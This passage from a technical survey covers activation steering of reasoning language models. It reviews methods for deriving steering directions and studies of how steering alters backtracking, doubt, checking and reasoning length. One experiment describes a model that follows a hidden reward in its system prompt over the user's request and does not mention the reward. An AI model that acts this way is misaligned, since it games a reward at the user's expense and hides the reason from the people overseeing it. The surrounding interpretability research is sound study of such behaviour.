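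Steering does not establish that a feature represents a way of reasoning. Amplifying a feature that represents only the word "wait" could still make the model write "wait", and the model might then continue with a check. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. Accuracy on AIME stayed the same for one feature and fell for the other two, while accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They too used twice the highest activation, but they studied a different kind of model and selected features differently. The contrast with the gains in the distilled Llama model is therefore hard to interpret.

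### Vectors trained by gradient descent

The third method searches for a vector that produces a result the researcher wants. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze all the weights of a model and added a vector, initially all zeros, at one layer. They then trained only this vector with standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using 16 attempts at each problem and a program to mark the answers.

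A single vector trained this way improved accuracy at most layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but none improved it as much as vectors trained at all layers together. The training didn't specify what the vectors should mean, so Sinii and colleagues had to interpret them afterwards.

The vector at the last layer of the Qwen model recovered more than half of the gain from full training. No layers follow it, so it can only raise or lower the scores of the next tokens, and it mainly made the word "To" more likely at the start of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The apparent improvement in mathematical reasoning therefore came largely from choosing a good opening word. The vector one layer earlier had a larger effect on accuracy. It too favoured "To", but it also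 promoted the symbols that begin a Python comment and favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution".

### From activation to text and back

In the fourth method, the researcher writes the desired change in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and describes it in a few paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and produces an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the original activation.

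This objective doesn't require readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this stage, the reconstructions captured about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, which rose to 60% to 80% after the main training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only a little worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

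To obtain a direction, a researcher edits a description, runs both versions through the reconstructor and subtracts:

Δ = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it normally rhymed this with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing rabbit to mouse, habit to house and carrots to cheese, and added the resulting direction at that token only. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some completions were odd.

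In another test, even numbers would earn a reward according to the system prompt, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, then used the edit to steer the model at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector. The first edit contained the word "mouse" and could simply have made that word more likely, whereas this edit concerned the reward and changed the model's choice of number.

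Researchers can apply the method to open-weight models, and Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several of them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the one for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. *VERS* (2026) edits descriptions of a model's activations at points where the model is about to start a check. The main training run for the Gemma-3-27B autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

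The descriptions also contain false statements, such as quotations that are not in the text the model has read. General themes are more often right than details. Removing a true statement from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to use this as a test of individual statements. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may also infer things that the activation does not contain. Directions from a sparse autoencoder carry less of this risk, but their labels come from later inspection, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

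### Why different vectors can produce the same behaviour

The direction in the two-number example was (3, 1). Suppose the later layers use only the first number of the activation. Then steering with (3, 1), (3, 0) or (3, −7) has the same effect on the output, so a researcher could not use steering to determine which of them is the "checking" direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the scores of the next tokens by about αJv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each number in the activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

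J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v therefore leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors work equally well. This argument requires that such a v₀ exists, and it is only approximate for large changes. J also differs between prompts, so a component that has no effect on one prompt may affect the output on another.

Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector hardly changed how classifiers rated the resulting text, with an average Cohen's d of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Vectors from two extraction methods also led to similar ratings, even though some pairs pointed in very different directions, such as those for sentiment in Llama, which had a cosine similarity of −0.54.

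This evidence is weaker than the algebra. If two nearly opposite vectors lead to similar ratings, perhaps neither changed the sentiment much. The outputs also differed in their next-token scores, which the classifiers did not detect. In the Qwen model, adding the random vector at the same length as the steering vector shifted these scores by about as much as the steering itself had.

Sinii and colleagues trained a new vector at each of layers 14 and 15, constrained to be at right angles to the existing one. Neither new vector did as well as the original. So the direction matters, even if much of a working vector can make no difference.

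Two vectors may also produce the same text in different ways. One could change what the network computes when a result looks doubtful, which then makes "Wait" likely. Another could raise the score of "Wait" directly, as the last-layer vector did with "To". In either case, the model continues from "Wait" once it is in the text and may write the same check. A researcher who sees only the check cannot tell which mechanism produced it, or whether the unsteered model uses either one when it writes "Wait" after "102."

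## Adding the direction while the model writes

After finding a direction, a researcher still has to decide how strongly to add it and at which tokens. Both decisions affect what the researcher can conclude from the results.

### Two ways to set the strength

The basic steering rule, h′ = h + α·v, adds the same amount to every activation. Activations differ in length, however, so the same addition can be a large change to one and a small change to another. A second rule scales the addition to the activation:

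h′ = h + α·‖h‖·v

Here v has length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose h = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and v = (0, 0, 1). With α = 0.2, the second rule adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 along v, giving (3, 4, 1), which points about 11 degrees away from h. With α = 1, it gives (3, 4, 5), which is 45 degrees away. The same values of α would turn an activation ten times as long, (30, 40, 0), by the same angles. Under the first rule, α = 1 turns (3, 4, 0) by about 11 degrees but (30, 40, 0) by only about 1 degree.

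Both rules also change the length, which grows from 5 to 7.1 in the 45-degree case. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied the two changes separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Simple classifiers recognized concepts such as sentiment and toxicity almost as well after the researchers rescaled all activations to the same length, but did little better than chance from the length alone. Length still affected fluency. When the researchers turned activations strongly towards a concept, letting them grow modestly longer lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8.

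Values of α from different papers are rarely comparable. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's mean activations when it reported high confidence and when it reported low confidence. They did not rescale this difference, so α = 1 adds all of it. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured strength in multiples of a feature's average size and used values from 15 to 70.

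### Which tokens to steer

| Tokens steered | What a changed answer shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Every generated token | The direction can affect the answer | Whether it acted on the reasoning, the answer or both |
| The first generated token | A brief push at the start is enough | Whether the text or the altered activations carried the effect |
| Paragraph breaks | Influencing the choice of the next step is enough | Which of the steered breaks mattered |
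| The reasoning but not the answer | The answer can change without steering during the answer itself | Whether the words of the reasoning carried the effect |

He et al. steered only at the first generated token, by amplifying one sparse autoencoder feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model to answer grade-school word problems without explanations. Steering raised accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3% and the average response length from 17 tokens to 83. It also made "Let", a common start to a worked solution, the most likely first token, where numbers and symbols had been most likely before. The effect was much weaker when the researchers amplified the same feature at a later token. The feature seems to start the model on a worked solution, much as the word "To" did in the experiments by Sinii et al.

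The word "Let" may not be the only cause of the text that follows it. The software's cache also holds the altered results from the layers after the steered one, and these can affect later tokens through attention. To exclude this effect, a researcher can give the same opening words to an unsteered copy of the model and let it continue.

Paragraph breaks are useful places to steer because the model often starts checking, trying something else or answering there. Steering only at the breaks avoids directly disturbing the calculations in between. SEAL, a 2025 method, used these breaks as control points. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is more selective, building its vector only from breaks where the model is likely to produce the same behaviour again if it regenerates the text that follows.

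Cheng and colleagues steered three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards confidence, starting either at the first token or after 5,000 tokens. For one of the models, Olmo 3, immediate steering shortened responses by 15.2% on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Delayed steering shortened them by 7.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The researchers suggest that early confidence makes a model skip useful checks at decisive steps. Delayed steering also left many responses unchanged, because responses to easy problems usually ended before 5,000 tokens. On AIME 2026, however, delayed steering lowered the distilled R1 model's accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 2.5 for immediate steering.

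Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, steered Qwen3-4B with vectors for emotions such as fear while it chose between gambles and sure payments. In several tasks, steering only the reasoning produced about the same shift in choices as steering all generated tokens. They infer that much of the effect passes through the reasoning. That is plausible, but altered activations in the cache could also have affected the answer, so the experiment does not show that the written words caused the shift.

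### Goodfire's experiments on DeepSeek-R1

The interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the full DeepSeek-R1 and steered the model with the autoencoders' features. It published the results in 2025 as *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in training that the model effectively processes them as part of the prompt. Goodfire also found attention sinks, which are tokens with far larger activations than usual, near the end of the opening. In other models, these normally appear at the start of the response.

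The second finding was that steering R1 worked only at some strengths. In one demonstration, the user asks "What is 1024 times 2?" and a division feature is meant to make R1 divide instead. In another, the user asks for the meaning of life, and an "answer quickly" feature shortens the thinking. When Goodfire increased some features beyond the strengths that worked, R1 went back to its normal behaviour, and its text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Other models typically become increasingly fixated on the steered concept until their output breaks down.

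Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 implicitly detects when its activations are badly disturbed and corrects for this. R1's training may have encouraged this behavior, since reasoning models often abandon an approach that isn't working. Goodfire presented both findings as early observations and had not systematically studied how often they occur or why.

Later results from distilled R1 models don't show the first problem. Cheng et al. shortened one model's reasoning by steering from the first token onward. He et al. steered another only at the first token, which raised its accuracy on the word problems from 36.8% to 74.8%. Both groups used different directions from Goodfire's, and neither steered the full R1, so the problem may be specific to the full model.

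McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B, which has no special training in reasoning, sometimes recovered while being steered. They asked it to explain everyday and technical subjects while they amplified an unrelated feature at every token. In one case, the model explained probability in terms of standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. It corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of responses, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. These corrections were most common at intermediate strengths. At higher strengths, the output became repetitive, whereas R1's had returned to normal.

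They also tested whether the model had to detect the steering internally to correct itself. When they gave the opening of a steered, off-topic response to the same model without steering, it corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, so reading off-topic text can be enough to trigger a correction. It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterwards. A steered continuation scored 8.7 for relevance with no text before it, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may remind the model of the question better than ordinary text does, or some further internal process may be involved.

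So recovery from steering is not unique to reasoning models, and at least part of it requires no awareness of internal states. Goodfire's explanation for R1 has not been tested.

### Signs of too much strength

The clearest signs that the direction has been added too strongly are in the text. The model may repeat itself, as McKenzie and colleagues saw, or never reach an answer. At high strengths, Cheng and colleagues' models typically wrote until they hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. The text may also change language. In the two Qwen-based models, the confidence direction corresponded to related words in several languages, so adding it strongly could introduce a Chinese word, and the model could then continue in Chinese.

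Steering can also damage the reasoning in text that stays fluent. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) classified the reasoning in responses that steering had successfully changed, and found that hallucinations made up a larger share as the steering strength increased. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, a moderate push towards fear made the model more cautious but left it sensitive to how much a gamble would pay on average. A large enough push made it less sensitive to the payoff. A researcher who looked only at how often the model refused to gamble could mistake this for stronger fear.

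Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, describe how increasing the strength generally makes the concept more prominent but makes the model follow instructions less well and write less fluently. They propose training a network that computes a different change for each token in several small steps. On Gemma-2-9B, this kept instruction following and fluency high across the range of strengths they tested, while both collapsed at high strengths with three older methods.

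Responses in which a grading program cannot find an answer can distort the results. If the program marks them wrong, it counts broken text as mathematical errors. If it drops them, the remaining responses may be to easier problems. Interpreting the results therefore requires knowing the share of unreadable answers at each strength.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to steer

The gpt-oss models, DeepSeek-R1 and some Qwen models have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, the router picks 4 of 128.

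The router computes a score for each expert by multiplying the activation by a matrix R. Steering just before the router changes the scores to

R(h + αv) = Rh + αRv

Suppose expert A has a score of 2.0 and expert B a score of 1.9, and each unit of α lowers A's score by 0.3 and raises B's by 0.1. At α = 0.2, A still leads by 1.94 to 1.92. At α = 0.3, B leads by 1.93 to 1.91. If only one of the two can be selected, B now processes the token instead of A, and the output can change abruptly.

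Changing only which experts a model uses can alter the text it writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) pushed Qwen3-30B-A3B to process a colon in Python code with the experts it normally uses for a colon in a clock time. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters the model wrote next, but made up only 2% with randomly chosen experts. The share was 21% when the researchers forced the choice at only the first token and 60% when they forced it at the first four, probably because each digit makes another more likely. Pushing the model towards experts for money made money words more probable but hardly changed the text.

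Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, removed the part of a vector that affects the router, so that Rv = 0, and corrected for changes at later routers. On 200 questions about common misconceptions, gpt-oss-20b preferred the true answer 41.0% of the time without steering, 42.0% with an ordinary steering method and 55.0% with their method. Part of that gain came from a more elaborate way of computing the vector, since their method reached only 47.5% with a plain difference of means. In a test of replacing single facts, the full method succeeded in 90.0% of cases, but the share of related facts the model still got right fell from 88.0% to 29.5%.

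Preserving the choice of experts may be less suitable for steering reasoning. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) trained a classifier on Qwen3-30B-A3B's router scores to predict which of six kinds of step, such as planning or checking, a token belonged to. It scored 0.61, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for a classifier that read the residual stream. If the choice of experts helps the model move from calculating to checking, removing a vector's effect on the router could remove some of the intended change.

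This also complicates Goodfire's comparison of R1 with other models. The company had previously released autoencoders for Llama models that don't use a mixture-of-experts architecture. If it compared R1 with those models, R1's unusual behaviour could come from its architecture as well as its reasoning training.

### Control directions

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output. To show that a direction's content matters, a researcher needs to add a control direction of the same size and compare the results. This also applies to flip rates, the share of cases in which steering changes the final answer.

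A run with α = 0 is the most basic control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used one to check that its experimental software reproduced the model's original responses. It also had the model always choose the most likely token, so that random sampling could not cause differences between runs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) added a random direction as a control, matching the real one's size at every token.

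A random direction can be too weak a control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to any particular direction that the later layers use, so it may have little effect even when any meaningful direction would have a large one. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) therefore used other features as the control. Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by about 4 points more than amplifying a random feature unrelated to reasoning.

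Wang and colleagues promoted or suppressed experts associated with particular kinds of step in four models, including gpt-oss, on four benchmarks. This shortened the output in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, while the same intervention on an equal number of random experts lengthened it in 14 of them. If a random disturbance can make a model write more, longer reasoning after steering is weak evidence, without a control, that a feature represents reflection or doubt.

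## How steering changes backtracking, doubt and checking

Backtracking, doubt and testing examples make up a larger share of the text that reasoning models write than of the text that ordinary models write, so researchers have often tried to steer these behaviors. Venhoff and colleagues did this in 2025 with four directions in three distilled R1 models, and several later studies build on their data or method.

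### Adding and subtracting four directions

The researchers had a language model write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic and probability to lateral thinking. The distilled models answered the tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages of their reasoning with the six kinds of step. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference of means, as described earlier, from up to ten tokens per passage.

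The researchers steered only backtracking, uncertainty, example testing and adding knowledge. They saw little sense in steering initialization, which happens once, at the start, or deduction, which every language model does. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they used the layers given earlier. In the smallest model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, they steered example testing at layer 15, backtracking at layer 17, and uncertainty and adding knowledge at layer 18.

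They then tried each direction on 50 new tasks. Adding a direction raised the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled with the matching behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. One task asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that a deck has 52 cards and 13 hearts, then started calculating. With the "adding knowledge" direction, it also listed the four suits, calculated that 39 cards are not hearts, and explained what combinations are for.

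These results concern the style of the reasoning, because the researchers counted labels rather than correct answers. They acknowledge that GPT-4o missed some instances of a behaviour and wrongly labelled others. The directions for uncertainty and backtracking had a moderate positive cosine similarity, but Venhoff and colleagues still consider them different mechanisms. To establish that, they would need to show that adding the uncertainty direction makes a model express more doubt without making it change course more often.

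### A direction from before the backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied only backtracking, in the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. They collected its reasoning on 300 prompts, had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtracked, and computed a difference of means. They also varied where they took the activations from. They measured the effect of steering by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

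The best direction came from layer 10, using activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. For example, if a model writes "So the product comes to 102, which looks about right. Wait, let me check," the most useful activations would be those around "So the product". A direction from these earlier tokens worked better than one from the backtracking itself. The model has not yet written "Wait" at that point, so the direction is less likely to represent only the vocabulary of backtracking.

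Ward and colleagues then ran the same texts through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made the distilled model. A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to answer questions or reason at length. Ward and colleagues computed a second direction from the base model's activations and added each direction to each model.

| Direction computed from | Effect on the reasoning model | Effect on the base model |
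|---|---|---|
| The reasoning model | More backtracking | No backtracking |
| The base model | More backtracking, to a similar extent | No backtracking |

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of roughly 42 degrees, which is much closer than unrelated directions would be. Some similarity is expected because the distilled model's weights started out as the base model's. The table is more informative because it shows that the base model already represents something that can trigger backtracking, but only the reasoning model backtracks in response. That response must have come from the later training. It is unclear what the direction represents. In the base model, it may represent that the argument in the sentence before a "Wait" is going badly, or only that the sentence is of a kind that often precedes a change of subject.

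### Does the direction simply promote "Wait"?

The direction might instead just raise the score of the word "Wait" directly. A vector added at layer 10 is still part of the residual stream after the last layer, where the network multiplies the activation by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token. The direct effect of a vector v on those scores is therefore W_U v. Ward and colleagues averaged this effect over all tokens containing "wait" or "but".

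The base model's layer-10 direction did not significantly boost words such as "Wait" directly. Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. Since steering with the layer-10 direction still produced more "Wait", the layers after the tenth must have turned the direction into a higher score for the word. They may have done so through something like an assessment of the argument, or through a simpler learned association.

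The researchers also compared the direction with five other changes to the activations: adding the mean activation, adding random noise, amplifying each activation, and adding the directions for deduction and for initialization. The backtracking direction produced "Wait" far more often than any of these. But random noise also made the word noticeably more common, and the text seemed to stay coherent.

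Ward and colleagues did not explain this result. It may be related to McKenzie and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrected itself after steering had pushed it off topic. Noise could cause small slips in the model's text, which the model then reacts to. If so, some of the extra "Wait"s under any steering vector would be a response to the disturbance. McKenzie and colleagues also found that self-correction depends partly on particular features. Switching off 26 features associated with it lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the rate was 4.2% with 26 comparable random features switched off. Repeating that test on a model disturbed by noise would show whether the extra "Wait"s depend on the same features.

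The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking. Unsteered activations lay along it through much of the text, including stretches with no backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. If the model normally used the direction to decide when to backtrack, activations should lie further along it just before a "Wait". Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several cues the model combines, which would also explain why steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Steering may also push activations beyond their usual range and set off backtracking in a way that rarely occurs naturally. Cheng and colleagues similarly caution that successful steering along their own directions does not guarantee that the model normally uses them to the same extent.

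### Steering a base model at the right moments

Adding one direction throughout a response did not make Ward and colleagues' base model backtrack. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead used several vectors, adding each only where a reasoning model would take the corresponding kind of step. They tested nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model made from it, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

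First, they trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence, and treated each of its 5 to 15 features as one kind of reasoning step. For each kind, they then used gradient descent to train a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made it more likely to choose the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed. A small network set the strength of the steering.

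Both models then read the same text as it grew. Where they agreed on the next token, the software wrote it. Where they disagreed, the autoencoder identified the kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model chose the token with the matching vector added. The measure of success was the share of the accuracy gap that this closed:

gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

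The table gives MATH-500 results for five of the pairs. Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned to reason only by reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B learned first from examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
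| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1.2% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning, although it was applied to only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. The paper gives an average of 11% for distilled models, but this matches the published results only if QwQ-32B is included. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%.

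Control runs on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, tested the parts of the method separately. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both pairs. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors of the same length made the base models perform worse than they did without steering. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model and none for the smaller.

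Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning the base model can already do, whereas distillation also changes how the model does them. The controls support the claim about reinforcement learning, because the vectors, the choice among them and the timing all mattered. But the reasoning model ran throughout and supplied both the choice and the timing, so the base model did not determine on its own when to reconsider.

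The accuracy gains also don't show how the vectors work. The researchers argue that a few vectors, applied only occasionally, could not contain the answers. That is convincing, but a vector could still help by making a good opening word more likely, such as "To" or "Let", which helped in earlier experiments. The researchers concede that recovery might be low for distilled models because of a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

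Their last pair in the table is the two models that Ward and colleagues studied. The near-zero recovery there is compatible with the finding that this base model already contains a backtracking direction, because the base model did not backtrack in response to it. The base model apparently lacks the behaviour that this direction triggers in the distilled model.

### One problem in 17, 12 and 45 steps

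In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) steered individual attention heads in the smallest distilled R1 model. An attention step has several heads working in parallel, each of which selects information from earlier tokens in its own way.

They split its reasoning at blank lines and called a step non-linear if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". For each attention head, they trained a probe (a simple classifier) to predict whether a step was non-linear from the head's activation at the blank line. They kept the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes and averaged each head's activations over the non-linear steps. At the end of every step, they subtracted a multiple of this average to suppress non-linear reasoning, or added it to encourage more.

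In the researchers' worked example, the model normally took 17 steps. After the ninth step, it was about to begin the next one with "alternatively". When the researchers suppressed non-linear reasoning at that point, the model continued linearly and finished in 12 steps. When they instead enhanced non-linear reasoning after the tenth step, it took 45 steps. All three runs reached the same correct answer.

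So the model did not need to change course on this problem, and 28 extra steps neither helped nor misled it. On 100 problems from MATH-500, where it took 22.83 steps on average, the number of non-linear steps increased with the steering strength. Steering the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes in the same way had little effect on the number of steps.

One worked example cannot show how often the extra steps are useless, and a harder problem might have needed the alternative. The vector was the average for non-linear steps, with nothing subtracted, so it included whatever all blank lines have in common. Steps counted as non-linear if they contained a keyword, so this method could not distinguish a vector that affected only the keywords from one that affected the reasoning.

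### Reconsidering, or only the words for it

These directions might change how the model assesses its solution, or they might just make words like "Wait" more likely. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) searched 32,768 features for those that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait" in the distilled Llama model. When they amplified some of the features that raised it, the model soon produced strings such as "WaitWait" without any reasoning.

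Amplifying features that lowered the probability of "wait" had more varied effects. On a question about three primes that add up to 100, the model might return to its first approach, recall something irrelevant, or settle on an answer. One feature made it repeatedly express doubt about nothing in particular, saying it didn't know how many primes it didn't know. The researchers then amplified four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of the model's responses to 100 problems. All four lengthened the typical response by at least a fifth. Accuracy stayed within three points of its original 81% for three of the features and fell to 61% for the fourth.

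Strong steering may also make the word "wait" a less reliable sign of backtracking. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing the word as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the highest steering strength. The researchers also read sentences found by keyword themselves and judged about 83% to be backtracking. Their figure was higher partly because GPT-4o had labelled some real backtracking as uncertainty.

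A prompt can also make a model write more phrases of reconsideration without making its answers more accurate. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, asked a model trained to predict the products of chemical reactions to consider alternatives. The model used phrases such as "let me reconsider" about 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve.

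Some evidence suggests that steering can also act on something closer to an evaluation. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) obtained a direction for Qwen3-8B without any examples of backtracking. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. The direction is the mean activation after the words that satisfy the rule minus the mean activation before them, measured in the first paragraph after the assistant discovered the rule.

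On competition mathematics, the unsteered model's activations decreased along this direction just before it backtracked. Subtracting the direction made the model backtrack more often, and adding it had the opposite effect. Steering also changed how often the model said that a partial solution would turn out correct. When the researchers asked instead whether the solution was incorrect, steering had the reverse effect on how often the model answered "yes", so the direction did not simply promote agreement. Unlike Ward and colleagues' direction, this one both tracked backtracking and influenced it.

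Cheng and colleagues found two directions that affected backtracking about equally but differed in their effect on stated confidence. One separated high from low stated confidence. The other separated the last time a model proposed its answer from earlier times, when it then kept reasoning. In Olmo 3, subtracting the confidence direction just after a proposed answer raised the probability of a word such as "Wait" by 0.36 and lowered the model's stated confidence by 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Subtracting the second direction raised the probability by 0.26 but lowered confidence by only 0.5 points. The negative end of the confidence direction promoted words like "questionable", while that of the second promoted "But" and "However".

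A direction that only changes which words a model writes may still lead to a real check. In *Self-Correction Bench*, a 2025 study of how models correct errors in their own text, adding "Wait" to the text substantially improved correction. A steering direction also increased correction, but seemed to work through a different mechanism.

### Measurements that could separate the two

One way to measure backtracking is to track the model's answer as it reasons. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason without writing text, so there are no words to count. It defines backtracking as one answer leading for at least three steps in a row, a different answer later leading for at least three, and the model ending with the second. A researcher could adapt this to a model that writes its reasoning by stopping it after every step and asking for an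 answer. This would miss checks that confirm the answer, which may be the majority of checks. Of Cheng and colleagues' unsteered responses, 84% to 89% contained only one distinct answer, though the models proposed it five to nine times on average.

Planting an error in the reasoning can help test whether steering changes how well a model checks its work or only how it words its reasoning. A researcher could begin the reasoning with "17 × 6 is 112", let the model continue with and without steering, and count how often it ends with 102. Repeating the test with the correct first line would show how often steering makes the model abandon a right answer. If a direction affects only wording, "Wait" should become more common after both the wrong and the correct first line, but corrections should not. If the direction promotes real reconsideration, the model should correct more planted errors than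 it would with a control direction, without abandoning many more correct answers. Starting the next sentence of an unsteered run with "Wait" would show the effect of the word alone.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, came close to this test, but they changed numbers in the earlier steps and kept the wording of a later, correct check fixed. In some cases the model still gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers. The researchers then added a direction, derived from the difference between steps that had affected the answer and steps that had not, to the activations at the check's tokens. At the best layer, this restored the correct answer in about 51% of the cases where the model had followed the altered numbers instead of the check.

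The words of the check were the same with and without steering, so the change must have been in how the model used them. The direction does not seem to represent doubt or even a preference for correct steps. In another test, Zhao and colleagues added the direction to incorrect steps that the model had so far ignored. On MATH problems, a distilled Qwen model then switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 49.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% when they added a random vector.

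## How steering changes the length of the reasoning

A model that writes fewer checks usually writes less, and shorter reasoning takes less compute to produce. Many researchers have therefore steered models specifically to reduce overthinking. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes overthinking as needlessly long or repetitive reasoning, such as twenty steps on a problem that takes three. Length can also change as a side effect, for example when steering pushes a model towards a particular decision and it deliberates for longer. Some experiments on length remove a third or half of the text and record how often the answer is still right, which gives evidence about whether the written reasoning explains the answer.

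### Three ways to shorten a text

Steering could shorten a model's reasoning in several ways that a token count does not distinguish. For example, an unsteered model might write "17 × 6 is 102. Wait, let me check. 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, and together that is 102." Steering could remove the check, which leaves "17 × 6 is 102." It could make the steps terser, as in "17 × 6 = 102. Check: 60 + 42 = 102." Or it could make the model stop reasoning early, perhaps right after "Wait, let me check", and go straight to its answer.

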